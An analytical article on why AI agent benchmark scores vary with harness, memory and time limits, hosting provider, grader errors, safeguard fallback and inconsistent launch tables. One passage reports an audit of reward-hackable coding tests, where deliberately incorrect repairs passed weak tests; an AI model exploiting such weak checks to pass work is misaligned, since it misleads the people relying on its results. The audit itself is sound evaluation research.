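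The sources also range in date from January 2025 to April 2026, and popular coding harnesses now get more than two new releases a day, according to a study that Liu and Han cite. Companies are more likely to publish a harness change that worked than one that didn't. The examples show that a harness can move a score by ten points or more, but they can't establish that harnesses usually matter more than models. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is observational.

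A controlled experiment compared three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with two runs of each combination. Harness H1 was deliberately minimal. H2 added context compression and retries, and H3 added self-checking and the ability to return to an earlier state.

| Model | H1 | H2 | H3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

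The variance across harnesses, averaged over the models, was 7.8 times the variance across models, averaged over the harnesses. Wang and colleagues prove that both averages include the interaction between model and harness. The model alone accounts for 3% of the variance in scores, the harness alone for 88% and the interaction for 9%.

The design made a result like this likely, because the researchers chose three models with almost identical scores on a coding leaderboard and compared a harness without basic error handling (H1) with two better ones (H2 and H3). Without H1, the ratio falls from 7.8 to about 3.4, so the harness effect is still larger. All three models also improved from H2 to H3, which is good evidence that self-checking and recovery helped on these tasks.

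The evidence for ranking reversals is much weaker. Zhang and colleagues count six reversals in nine comparisons, but three of them depend on a lead of half a point, or one task in 200 attempts. In the first run alone, those comparisons were ties. The other three involve leads of 2 to 5 points, which 100 tasks can't reliably distinguish from chance. No score changed by more than one task between the two runs, although the rerun variation Liu and Han measured on most of SWE-bench Verified would typically produce a difference of about two tasks. The reason for this close agreement is unclear, so it is a poor guide to the true noise.

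Larger grids give quite different results. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models in five harnesses on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting emails and listings, with nine attempts at each task for every combination of model and harness. Several of the researchers maintain OpenClaw, the harness with the highest average, though it led the runner-up by only 0.01 points. In the table, the split for the three leading models is calculated from the published scores, and the interaction in the *ShellBench* rows includes run-to-run noise.

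| Models compared | Model | Harness | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ShellBench*, 11 models | 95.7% | 0.4% | 4.0% |
| *ShellBench*, top five | 65.6% | 16.5% | 17.9% |
| *ShellBench*, top three | 1.7% | 55.4% | 43.0% |
| *MedicalHarness*, five models | 58% | 12% | 12% |

The remaining 18% in *MedicalHarness* is variation between repeated runs. Shi and colleagues measured the effects differently, on 54 benchmarks, and found that the range between models was 5.2 times the range between harnesses. Their eight models ranged from GPT-5-nano to Claude Opus 4.6, so we would expect a large model effect.

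On *ShellBench*, the model's share of the variance falls from 96% to 2% when only the set of models compared changes, so there is no general answer to whether the model or the harness matters more. Zhang and colleagues limit their claim to comparable models. This makes it partly true by definition, because the model's share has to be small when models have nearly equal average scores. The claim is still useful because readers mostly argue about models that are close together. The choice of harnesses also has a large influence. Without Claude Code, the model and the harness each account for a little over a third of the variance among the top three.

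*ShellBench* also provides better evidence of a reversal. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.2 by 4.3 points in Pi, a small open-source harness, but trailed it by 7.6 in Claude Code. Repeated runs typically varied by about 2 points, too little to explain a swing of almost 12 points.

### Standard harnesses, native harnesses and grids

Besides using a standard harness or a full grid, evaluators can run each model in a native harness, which is software built for its developer's models. These three designs measure different things.

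| Design | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard harness | Which model does best with this software? | The software may suit some models better |
| Native harnesses | Which complete product does best? | The model's effect can't be separated from the harness's |
| Full grid | How much comes from each, and does the ranking hold? | It costs more, and the averages depend on which harnesses are included |

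A standard harness can unintentionally favour a model. Developers may train a model on records of work in a particular harness, which teaches it that harness's tools and conventions. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained this way lost up to 29 points when moved to another harness. On *ShellBench*, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol each scored 7 to 8 points lower in Claude Code than they did on average. OpenAI's models also made more than twice as many tool calls in Claude Code as their average.

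Simple harnesses aren't neutral either. In Liu and Han's test, Qwen3.8-27B ran out of context on 11 of the 45 hard tasks with mini-SWE-agent, which doesn't compress the context, though it also failed most of these in the other harnesses. Shi and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 gave up on difficult tasks more often in Terminus-2 than in Codex. Even METR's two general harnesses seem to suit different models. In preliminary measurements, Claude Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct, a simple loop of actions and results, and GPT-5 did better in Triframe, which proposes and rates several actions before each step. Using the same harness for both would have put one model at a disadvantage.

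Native harnesses avoid that disadvantage but have others. Epoch AI warns that customising the harness for each model risks tuning it to the benchmark. The native harness is also not always the best one. On *ShellBench*, GPT-6 Astra did best in Pi and Claude Fable 5.2 did best in Hermes, both independent harnesses, although *Harness-Bench* (2026) cites a finding that proprietary models do best in their developers' own systems.

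The choice of harness makes little difference to some comparisons. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) ran Claude, GPT and Kimi models on AI research tasks in Claude Code, in their native harnesses and in OpenCode, and the models ranked in the same order each time. The best score of three attempts hardly changed, but Kimi's average was 0.055 higher in its native harness than in Claude Code, so the native harness mainly made Kimi's results more consistent.

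When models are close, the design can determine the winner. Koc and colleagues' scores for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 support five different comparisons:

| Comparison | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 | Astra's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both in Pi | 65.3% | 61.0% | 4.3 points |
| Both in Claude Code | 55.4% | 63.0% | −7.6 points |
| Each in its native harness | 64.7% | 63.0% | 1.7 points |
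| Each in its best harness | 65.3% | 65.3% | 0 points |
| Average of all five harnesses | 62.5% | 61.9% | 0.6 points |

Choosing each model's best harness after seeing the results also inflates both scores slightly, because some of the highest results are partly luck. The average depends on which harnesses are included, and without Claude Code, Astra's average lead would be 2.7 points instead of 0.6.

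A full grid of models and harnesses can be inexpensive. The nine combinations in Zhang and colleagues' experiment cost about $216 in total, while Shi and colleagues spent over $300,000 on their 54 benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues consider two models in two harnesses the smallest useful grid. Each combination needs at least one rerun, because with single runs an apparent reversal could easily be noise.

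## Hardware limits, model providers and graders

Besides the model and the harness, a score depends on the limits of the machine that runs the model's commands, the provider that serves the model, and the grader. The formula includes the machine (E) and the grader (G) but not the provider, which can change how the model (M) behaves.

### Memory limits on Terminal-Bench

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) began when the company's Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores didn't match the official leaderboard. As many as 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

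Container software reserves a minimum amount of memory and processing power for each container and sets a maximum, above which it can kill the container. Terminal-Bench recommends one figure per task, and Anthropic had used it as both the minimum and the maximum. That leaves no room for short spikes, which are common in agent work. *AgentCgroup* (2026) recorded memory use changing by up to 2.9 GB within a second, and nearly all the bursts came while the agent was using a tool. The official leaderboard ran on a service that let containers exceed the figure briefly.

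Anthropic then ran the benchmark at six resource settings, from strict enforcement (1×) to no cap, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks.

| Setting | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with 1× |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 5.8% | – |
| 3× | 2.1% | About 2 points higher, within noise |
| No cap | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Raising the hardware limits from 1× to 3× mostly prevented crashes and hardly changed the score, because most of the attempts that crashed at 1× would have failed anyway. Removing the limits entirely cut errors by another 1.6 points but raised success by almost 4. Even if every attempt saved from a crash had succeeded, that would leave more than 2 points of the rise unexplained. According to Anthropic, the tasks had become easier because agents could now use approaches that need a lot of memory, such as installing large packages or running heavy test suites.

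In one task, which involves fitting a Bayesian network, a tight memory limit can favour some models over others. Some models start by installing the usual Python data science packages, and under a tight limit they run out of memory before writing any of the solution. Others write the mathematics using only Python's standard library, which takes far less memory.

Anthropic saw the same direction of effect in its other models but did not rigorously test other developers' models. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, partly fill that gap. They ran 13 closed models on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with and without its memory and time limits, five times each, and found that removing the limits raised pass@1 by roughly 5% to 10%. Because they removed both limits together, their result doesn't show how much each contributed.

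The effect is smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each at several memory settings, and the score was 1.54 points higher with five times the baseline memory.

Anthropic advises readers to doubt leaderboard leads below 3 points until the evaluators have documented and matched their resource settings. The threshold is a rule of thumb based mostly on one benchmark, where scores under moderate settings differed by just under 2 points and sampling error added 1 or 2 more. It is probably too strict for tests that need little memory, and too lenient if one evaluator enforced resource limits strictly and another set none.

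### Time limits and the speed of the model

Time limits can matter even more. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that over half of the failed attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1 had run out of time. The share ranged from 18% in Gemini CLI, Google's coding harness, to 68% in Claude Code. At the standard limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex than in Terminus-2. When the researchers allowed up to 32 times as long, most of that gap disappeared and a 30-point gap for GPT-5.4 mini shrank to 5, so much of the apparent harness effect was a difference in speed.

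Speed also depends on who serves the model. *Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 services running the open model gpt-oss-120B and measured output speeds from 248 to 2,988 tokens per second. In an hour of continuous output, the slowest would produce about 0.9 million tokens and the fastest about 10.8 million. If an evaluator sets only a time limit, the same model can therefore have a very different token budget on each service. Anthropic has also noticed that pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because of traffic on the model's servers, though it has not measured this formally.

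Evaluators have chosen limits in two ways. For Terminal-Bench 2.1, Buchanan and colleagues adjusted inadequate limits to give at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and grader needed, or used the nearest multiple to the original proposal. This makes every task feasible while keeping its difficulty close to what its author intended. For version 4.0, the Terminal-Bench team followed Anthropic's method of running the tasks with ample resources and then looking for a setting that would not affect the scores. It settled on a flat limit of eight hours per task. Frontier models now rarely reach the limit, although Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes did. The longer limit seems better for measuring what a model can do, but a tighter one is reasonable if the evaluator also wants to test speed.

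### The same open model from different providers

Anyone can host a model with public weights, so evaluators often use a hosting provider instead of running the model themselves. Epoch AI tested how much the choice of provider matters by running several open models on GPQA Diamond through many providers, keeping everything else the same. It averaged four runs, retried each question up to three times after an error, and scored any remaining errors as wrong answers.

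The differences were largest for GLM-4.6, from the Chinese company Z.ai. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, its scores across 15 providers ranged from around 80% to below 40%. A 40-point gap on 198 questions is too large to be due to chance, even with a single run.

Epoch AI found several causes. Some providers refused requests because too many arrived at once. Others returned empty answers, or cut answers off because their actual length limit was lower than advertised. A few responses timed out, and occasionally a model repeated the same passage until it ran out of tokens.

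The scoring rule gives no credit for refused requests, so it makes the gap between providers look larger than the difference in the quality of their answers. A provider that refuses half the requests can't score above 50%, however well it runs the model. Epoch AI chose the rule to test the providers and doesn't use it for its public results. An evaluator who retried until the errors stopped would probably have found a much smaller range of scores.

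Scores can also depend on how requests reach the provider. The hosting company Fireworks was among the best providers of GLM-4.6 when Epoch AI sent it requests directly. When the requests went through OpenRouter, a service that passes them on to many hosts, Fireworks produced rate-limit errors and empty or shortened answers. A low score therefore doesn't prove that a host has altered the model.

OpenRouter did not correctly pass the requested reasoning effort to Amazon Bedrock, so gpt-oss performed the same there at low, medium and high effort. More retries would not have fixed this, and because nothing crashed, an evaluator who tested only one level would have had no obvious sign of a problem.

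Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, ran into similar problems. Its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* says that wrong sampling settings caused many of the odd benchmark scores users reported. The company began enforcing the right settings on its own service, but then found widespread differences between that service and other hosts. It now publishes tests that hosts can run to check their copies of the model.

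Smaller differences in scores can remain even when every request succeeds. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) compared inference engines, the programs that run a model on its hardware, and found that changing the engine often moved accuracy by several points. The models still ranked in the same order in 19 of 20 combinations of engine and benchmark, mostly because their scores were far apart.

### MiniMax's 23-point difference

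The interface between a harness and a model can also lose information. The Chinese developer MiniMax (2025) reported that its M2 model scored 87 on τ²-bench, a successor to the customer-service test τ-bench, when it could see its reasoning from earlier steps, and 64 when it could not. The company blamed OpenAI's widely used Chat Completions interface, which has no standard way to send that reasoning back to the model. An agent connected through it may have to work out its plan again after every tool call.

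The same change made a difference of 12.6 points on BrowseComp, a web research test, but only 2.2 on SWE-bench Verified. A programming agent can reread the files it has edited, which may be why the change affects its score less. MiniMax recommends its own service in the same post and doesn't give the number of runs, so the exact differences may not be reliable. The explanation is plausible, though, and a 23-point gap would be hard to produce by chance. Evaluators who connect every model through one common interface to be fair may be putting some models at a disadvantage.

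### Scoring attempts that failed for technical reasons

The evaluator's rule for crashed attempts also affects the score. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts and solves 500, and 58 of the others end in infrastructure errors, matching Anthropic's 5.8% rate. Counting the errors as failures gives a score of 50.0%. Excluding them gives 500/942, or 53.1%. Rerunning them gives between 50.0% and 55.8%, depending on how many succeed. The first two rules produce scores 3.1 points apart, which is more than the 3-point lead that Anthropic tells readers to doubt.

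Gupta and colleagues count every failure, whatever its cause, to avoid inflating the score. Anthropic's results support this approach when memory limits cause the failure, since most of its crashed attempts would have failed anyway. But a provider's outage may affect easy and hard tasks alike, in which case leaving out those attempts causes little bias.

*Accelerate Bench* (2026), a test of making programs run faster, sensibly excludes runs interrupted by outside services or infrastructure cancellations but still grades runs in which the agent used up the memory. DeepSWE, a coding benchmark from the training-data company Datacurve, excludes provider and infrastructure errors and counts timeouts as failures, according to Epoch AI. A timeout can be the provider's fault if its servers were slow, so no rule perfectly separates the agent's failures from outside ones. Rerunning is the best remedy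 for outages, provided the evaluator also reruns affected attempts that happened to succeed, or decides which to rerun without looking at the grades.

### How graders make mistakes

On a multiple-choice test, a model that picks the right option but writes it in an unexpected format gets no credit unless the grader's search pattern allows for that format. A grader that accepts small numerical errors can mark wrong answers as correct. With a tolerance of 0.01%, for example, it would accept 20,001 when the answer is exactly 20,000.

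Coding graders run tests, which may reject a correct program or accept a faulty one. If p is the share of a model's solutions that are really correct, a is the share of wrong solutions the grader accepts and r is the share of correct ones it rejects, the expected score is

S = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a.

Datacurve tried to measure both false positives and false negatives in SWE-bench Pro and DeepSWE. It drew 30 tasks at random from each benchmark, ran 10 model configurations on them three times each, and used a language model to judge whether each solution worked. For SWE-bench Pro, Datacurve's website gives rates of 8% false positives and 25% false negatives, while VentureBeat gives 8.5% and 24%. VentureBeat gives rates of 0.3% and 1.1% for DeepSWE.

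With VentureBeat's figures for SWE-bench Pro, a model that really solves 60% of tasks would score 49.0%, and one that solves 80% would score 62.5%. Grading errors would shrink the 20-point lead to 13.5 points. They could reverse the order only if the error rates differed between models, which could happen if one model's code tends to resemble the original repair more closely.

But these figures can't apply to every model. If the tests rejected 24% of correct solutions, even a perfect model would score only 76%, yet OpenAI reports a top score of 80.3% on the public tasks. The small sample may partly explain this, since with only 30 tasks the margin of error on the 24% could be about 15 points, despite the roughly 900 attempts. Some models may also have found the original repairs. Gupta and colleagues discovered that the public SWE-bench Pro containers included later project history, which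 raised the scores of affected models by up to 6.9%.

The judging model can also be wrong. If it misses a bug that the tests catch, the method records the tests as having rejected a correct solution. The write-up of a talk by Datacurve engineer James Shi (2026), *DeepSWE*, therefore calls the result disagreement between judge and grader rather than a true error rate. Datacurve also has an interest in the outcome, because it made DeepSWE. Still, a generally careless judge would have often disagreed with DeepSWE's tests too, and OpenAI's separate review by engineers found many faulty tests in SWE-bench Pro. There is good evidence that SWE-bench Pro's grader makes many mistakes, but the exact rates are uncertain.

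Running the official solutions through the grader is a way to check it without a judge. When Kim (2026) did this in *Auditing DeepSWE*, all 113 solutions failed because Kim's machine lacked a Docker plug-in. After Kim installed it, four (3.5%) still failed. Kim could not tell whether the cause was the tasks, unreliable tests or changes in outside software.

Wrong acceptances are harder to find because people rarely investigate a pass. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, wrote deliberately incorrect repairs for 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and the tests for 28.5% of the tasks accepted at least one. This figure doesn't measure how often models benefit from weak tests. Models scored 14 points higher on the weakly tested tasks than on others that humans had rated equally difficult, but those weakly tested tasks may be easier in ways the ratings missed.

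Some benchmarks routinely use a second model to grade answers. Epoch AI says the choice of grader can noticeably affect scores, but gives no figure. The effect is probably small when the grader compares a short answer with a key. The very low rate of false acceptances on Humanity's Last Exam suggests this. Deciding whether a long program works is much harder. If an evaluator replaces the grader with a newer model, old and new scores may differ even for identical answers.

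### What evaluators need to state

Some evaluators already publish parts of this information.

| Condition | What to state | Published example |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | Floor and ceiling for memory and processors, and the type of hardware | Anthropic's floor of 1× and ceiling of 3× for Claude Opus 4.6, which Buchanan and colleagues cite |
| Time | The limit per attempt, and whether waiting for the provider counts | Eight hours per task in Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
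| Provider | The host, any intermediary, the interface, the settings and the dates of the test | The sampling settings and length limits that Kimi lists for each benchmark |
| Errors | Which errors lead to a rerun, an exclusion or a zero, and how many of each occurred | DeepSWE's rule for timeouts and provider errors |
| Grader | The version of the tests or answer parser, and the name, version and prompt of any judging model | Terminal-Bench's version numbers |

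The date of a test matters because providers fix faults in how they serve models. Epoch AI found that providers served the then-new GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than older models, so a test in the week of a model's release may give a lower score than the same test a month later.

Version numbers are most useful when they show which old results are still valid. Terminal-Bench now raises the first number when a change to the tasks or resources requires new model runs, the second when evaluators only need to regrade existing answers, and the third when old scores remain valid. Datacurve's *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026) shows why this matters. It kept the benchmark's 113 tasks but moved grading to a clean container, repaired outdated dependencies and removed some unreliable tests. Most scores moved by a few points, but Gemini 3.5 Flash rose from 28% to 37%.

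## How model scores and agent scores are mixed in release tables

When a developer launches a model, it usually publishes a table with models' names across the top and benchmarks down the side. The developer tests the new model itself, choosing the harness and the effort level, which controls how much the model reasons before it answers. It mostly copies rival models' scores from other companies' model reports or from public leaderboards. The table's layout suggests that every model was given the same tests, and the developer identifies the harnesses only in a footnote or another document.

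Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 shows these steps on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Anthropic ran its own models in Claude Code, with 10 or 15 attempts at each task. It took the 37.3% score for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from the public leaderboard, where the model ran in Codex. These are agent-system scores from two native harnesses. The card's detailed section identifies them as such, but its summary table gives only the models' names.

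Other companies then copy scores from tables like this one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a launch post from the same week, repeats Anthropic's 55.8% for Fable 5.1 but uses the leaderboard's 44.5% for the older Fable 5, which scored 42.0% in Anthropic's own test. Fable 5.1 therefore improves on its predecessor by 13.8 points in Anthropic's table and by 11.3 in OpenAI's. The difference is small, but scores in the same row can come from different tests, even when both models are from one company.

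### Four DeepSWE scores

In the first days of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta each published a score on version 1.1 of the coding benchmark DeepSWE. In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026) points out that the four scores don't come from one controlled experiment, although they look like a leaderboard.

| Model | Score | Who ran the test | Harness | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
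| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.4% | Anthropic | Not named | Maximum |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73.7% | Google or Datacurve | Probably mini-SWE-agent | Probably high |
| GPT-6 Astra | 74.1% | Probably Datacurve | Mini-SWE-agent | Extra high |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 75.4% | Meta | Mini-SWE-agent | Maximum |

Anthropic averaged five runs and doesn't name the harness. Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* doesn't name one either, and the model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), refers readers to a separate page for the methods. LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.1*, which collects scores and their origins, lists a nearly identical 73.8% for the same model from Datacurve. Datacurve runs all 113 tasks four times, for a total of 452 attempts. 333 successes in 452 attempts give 73.7%, and 333 in 451 give 73.8%, so the two scores could come from the same runs, with one attempt excluded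 under Datacurve's rule for provider errors.

OpenAI's post has only a general note that it ran its GPT evaluations in its research environment or through its API. But LLM Reference attributes a score of exactly 74.1% to Datacurve's own test of GPT-6 Astra, so OpenAI probably printed Datacurve's result. According to the developer site Tenten, Meta ran Muse Spark 1.3 itself in mini-SWE-agent and took its rivals' scores from Datacurve's leaderboard.

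Three of the four scores therefore probably come from the same minimal harness. Epoch AI notes that Datacurve currently uses it for every model on its board. Marie describes the conditions as "partly disclosed, and sometimes materially different". That criticism fits Fable 5.1 well, but the other three scores are closer to a fair comparison than Marie suggests, though the launch posts don't make this easy to find out.

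The top three launch scores are too close together to rank, since they span only 1.7 points, or about two tasks. A score of 75% on a single run of 113 tasks has a 95% margin of error of about 8 points by the usual formula. If half of the variance comes from differences between tasks, four runs reduce the margin to about 6 points. *DeepSWE Benchmark updated with GLM 5.2 and updated results for other models* (theanonymousone, 2026), which reproduces Datacurve's June leaderboard, gives margins of 4 points for Claude Fable 5 and 6 points for GPT-5.5, but these cover only the variation between runs.

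Fable 5.1's 8-point deficit to Muse Spark 1.3 is probably too large to be run-to-run noise, but it may be due to the unnamed harness or the grader rather than weaker coding. Anthropic reviewed failed attempts and found that Fable 5.1 had sometimes done more than an ambiguous task required, such as checking inputs and raising errors, and failed the hidden tests as a result. Anthropic has an interest in that explanation and doesn't say how many attempts were affected.

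Copying the score into another table made it more misleading. OpenAI lists Fable 5.1 at 67.4% and Fable 5 at 69.9%, which makes the newer model look worse at coding. But the 67.4% comes from Anthropic's test, while the 69.9% matches the 70% on Datacurve's board. Fable 5.1 may really be worse, but readers can't tell from these two scores.

Rounding can change the order of models. The software company Vellum reports that Google's table has Claude Opus 5 at 74.0%, 0.3 points ahead of Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI's table has Opus 5 at 73.7% and Gemini at 73.8%. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3* also lists Opus 5 at 74.0%, and it lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 73.0%, compared with 72.7% in the other two tables. Datacurve's web page shows whole percentages, so Meta seems to have copied rounded numbers and added a decimal place.

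The prompt can also vary within a row. FrontierCode, another coding benchmark, fails any repair that changes files outside the task, even if the change is useful. Anthropic found that telling Fable 5.1 to be brief reduced such changes, but it reported the model's score without that instruction, 63.6% on the benchmark's extended set. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra a message telling it to avoid "unrelated cleanup and unnecessary complexity", and Astra scored 64.5%. OpenAI disclosed the message, which resembles one that Codex uses, and says it did not optimise the wording for the test. Still, only Astra got advice aimed at a known cause of lost points, which could easily account for its lead of 0.9 points.

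### Several scores for Claude Opus 5

The launch tables also give different scores for a model that was not the subject of any of the launches. OSWorld 2.0 has 108 long tasks on a desktop computer and uses both partial and strict scoring. AutomationBench, from the software company Zapier, tests business workflows such as updating customer records across several apps.

| Table | OSWorld 2.0, partial | OSWorld 2.0, strict | AutomationBench |
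|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 75.4% | 39.6% | 26.9% |
| OpenAI | 70.2% (offline tasks) | – | 26.9% |
| Meta | 68.3% | 31.4% | 50.3% |

The gap between Anthropic's and Meta's scores on OSWorld 2.0 is probably due to different versions of the tasks. The choice between partial and strict scoring doesn't explain it, because Anthropic's scores are higher under both. Anthropic used the benchmark's August 2026 release with later repairs, including fixes to the task setup and grading scripts that it had reported to the benchmark's creators. It warns that the results aren't directly comparable with those from earlier releases. Anthropic reran Opus 5 and Fable 5 on the repaired tasks, so its own models can be compared with one another.

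OpenAI used only the tasks that work without internet access, and says the benchmark's creators reproduced the Claude result. The choice of tasks seems to make little difference. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% in OpenAI's table and 62.7% in Meta's, a gap of 3.0 points, and the gap for Opus 5 is 1.9 points. The repairs could plausibly explain the remaining difference of about 5 points between OpenAI's and Anthropic's values for Opus 5, although no published test isolates their effect. According to Marie, Google copied Anthropic's 75.4% into its own table.

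The gap on AutomationBench is much larger, and it isn't specific to Opus 5. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 19.6% in Anthropic's table and 46.7% in Meta's. Anthropic's values come from Zapier's leaderboard, which uses a private set of tasks and strict scoring. A different set of tasks or partial credit could raise every model's score by this much, but Meta doesn't specify the tasks or the scoring rule on its product page, so the cause is unknown.

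A model that appears in both tables can at least help readers avoid a bad comparison. Opus 5 scored 0.7 points higher than Muse Spark 1.3 in Meta's table and 14.5 points lower than GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's. Astra is therefore probably better than Muse at this kind of work, even though Muse's reported score (49.6%) is higher than Astra's (41.4%). The inference is rough, because a change of tasks or harness may not affect all models equally.

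### Fallback and scores shared between models

Some scores under a single model's name include work by another model. Anthropic releases its most capable model in two forms with identical weights. Claude Fable is generally available and has extra safeguards, while Claude Mythos has fewer and is for vetted users. The Fable 5 system card (Anthropic, 2026) says that Fable's classifiers look for requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, copying the model's abilities into another model, and developing frontier AI. When a classifier flags a request in Anthropic's apps, the app sends it to a Claude Opus model and tells the user, a process called fallback. The API blocks flagged requests unless the developer has turned on fallback.

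In most of Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 4.8 took over blocked cybersecurity tasks and Opus 5 took over blocked biology tasks. But on OSWorld 2.0, both Fable models scored zero on tasks where the safeguards intervened, and on AutomationBench, only Fable 5 scored zero on such tasks. Fable 5.1 scored 31.4% on AutomationBench, up from 17.1% for Fable 5. Zeeb (2026) notes in *Claude Fable 5.1 & Claude Mythos 5.1 Benchmarks Explained* that Fable 5's zeros account for part of the increase.

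Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives the clearest measurement of fallback's effect. Vals AI ran the model with both Opus models available as fallbacks, then recalculated its scores, counting every task that used a fallback as a failure.

| Benchmark | With fallback | Assisted tasks count as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 85.02% | 79.03% |
| Legal Research Bench | 55.29% | 54.33% |
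| Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark | 6.67% | 5.83% |
| SRE Bench | 22.90% | 10.69% |

On Terminal-Bench 2.1, 23 of 267 tasks involved fallback. The two scores correspond to 227 and 211 successes, so 16 of the 23 assisted tasks succeeded. On SRE Bench, which tests software reverse-engineering, 195 of 262 tasks involved fallback. Fable 5.1 was credited with 60 successes, or 22.90%, but 32 of them included work by another model, so it would be misleading to call 22.90% Fable 5.1's own score.

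Counting all assisted tasks as failures can understate the main model's performance, because the assisting model may have done very little of the work. In Anthropic's tests of teams of agents on ProgramBench, where models rebuild a program without seeing its code, an Opus model completed at least one turn in 72% of the episodes but under 1% of all turns. Treating those episodes as failures would cap the score at 28%, even though Fable 5.1 took nearly all the turns. The share of turns doesn't settle which model deserves the credit, since a single turn can be decisive, but it is much more informative alongside the share of tasks. Anthropic recommends using these results only to compare harnesses.

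Mythos has fewer safeguards than Fable, so its scores are a better guide to what the underlying model can do. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, 5.1 percentage points higher than Fable 5.1. Zeeb attributes the gap to tasks where an earlier, less precise version of the cybersecurity safeguards intervened, and reports that Anthropic expects the gap to shrink.

Safeguards can also differ between models in the same row. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 with safeguards and fallback on Toolathlon, a test of office and web tools, but tested its other models without them. Fable 5.1 scored 77.8% and Opus 5 scored 80.6%. Fable 5.1 used fallback in 11 of its 324 attempts, and the classifiers stopped another four. If all four had succeeded, Fable 5.1 would still have scored only 79.0%, so the stopped attempts can't explain the whole gap.

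When scores are copied from other sources, one model's column can mix results from even more systems. In OpenAI's table, the column for Claude Fable 5.1 includes Anthropic's own DeepSWE score, Mythos's score on ExploitGym (a test of exploiting software flaws), and a medical score that OpenAI measured with Opus 5 as the fallback. OpenAI explains the last two in footnotes. It also leaves the Fable models out of three life-science benchmarks because the models refused most questions.

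### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 puts a model in unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so the model has to work out the rules and the goal. In its table, OpenAI lists scores of 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra, 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI states in a footnote that Astra ran in OpenAI's own harness, with two settings changed to match real use more closely, and that the changes do not specifically target this benchmark.

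*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by the benchmark's maintainer, ARC Prize, reports results from two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own features for managing context. For Astra, it preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations.

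| Effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |

Astra's best score in the Standard harness was 62.7%, so changing the harness raised its best result by 37 points. Effort level also mattered less with the adapter. Across all six levels, scores ranged from 96.7% to 99.9% with the adapter, compared with 17.5% to 62.7% in the Standard harness. On games that both setups solved, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens. Astra may have had to reconstruct its reasoning repeatedly in the Standard harness, as the MiniMax model apparently did when it lost its earlier reasoning.

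ARC Prize separates the two results because they measure different things, much as tests in standard and native harnesses do. It will publish both on its leaderboard with clear labels. It treats results from a harness called PRO-LONG as a separate, third type. In that harness, Astra could write and run code, and it built maze solvers and other tools for particular games. ARC Prize attributes those results to the model and tools together, partly because the people who set the human baseline had no such tools.

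The adapter score is legitimate, since Astra got no game-specific help and customers can use the same features, but it doesn't belong in an unlabelled row with scores from the Standard harness. A commenter in the forum thread *GPT-6 Astra*, posted by kibae, quotes an estimate from the published scorecard that GPT-5.6 Sol would score roughly 30% in Astra's harness. If that estimate is right, Astra's lead over Sol with the adapter is about 70 points, not the 92 in OpenAI's table. If Sol's 7.8% came from the Standard harness, as the comment implies, Astra's lead in that harness is about 55 points. Astra is far ahead in both comparisons, but mixing the harnesses exaggerates its lead.

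### When copied scores are fair

Copying a rival's score can be fairer than retesting its model, because the rival knows how to get the best results from it. A company testing a competitor's model may choose unsuitable tools or prompts, and has little incentive to fix them. Marie accepts that copying can be preferable if the source is named and the test is the same. Marie mainly objects to giving the new model a fresh, well-tuned test while its rivals get older or less favourable numbers.

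Meta tried to address this in its methodology for the first Muse Spark model by reporting either each rival's published score or Meta's own reproduction, whichever was more favourable to the rival. If both tests are fair and equally noisy, this slightly favours the rival, because the higher of two measurements is on average 0.56 standard errors above the true score. With a standard error of 3 points, that is about 1.7 points.

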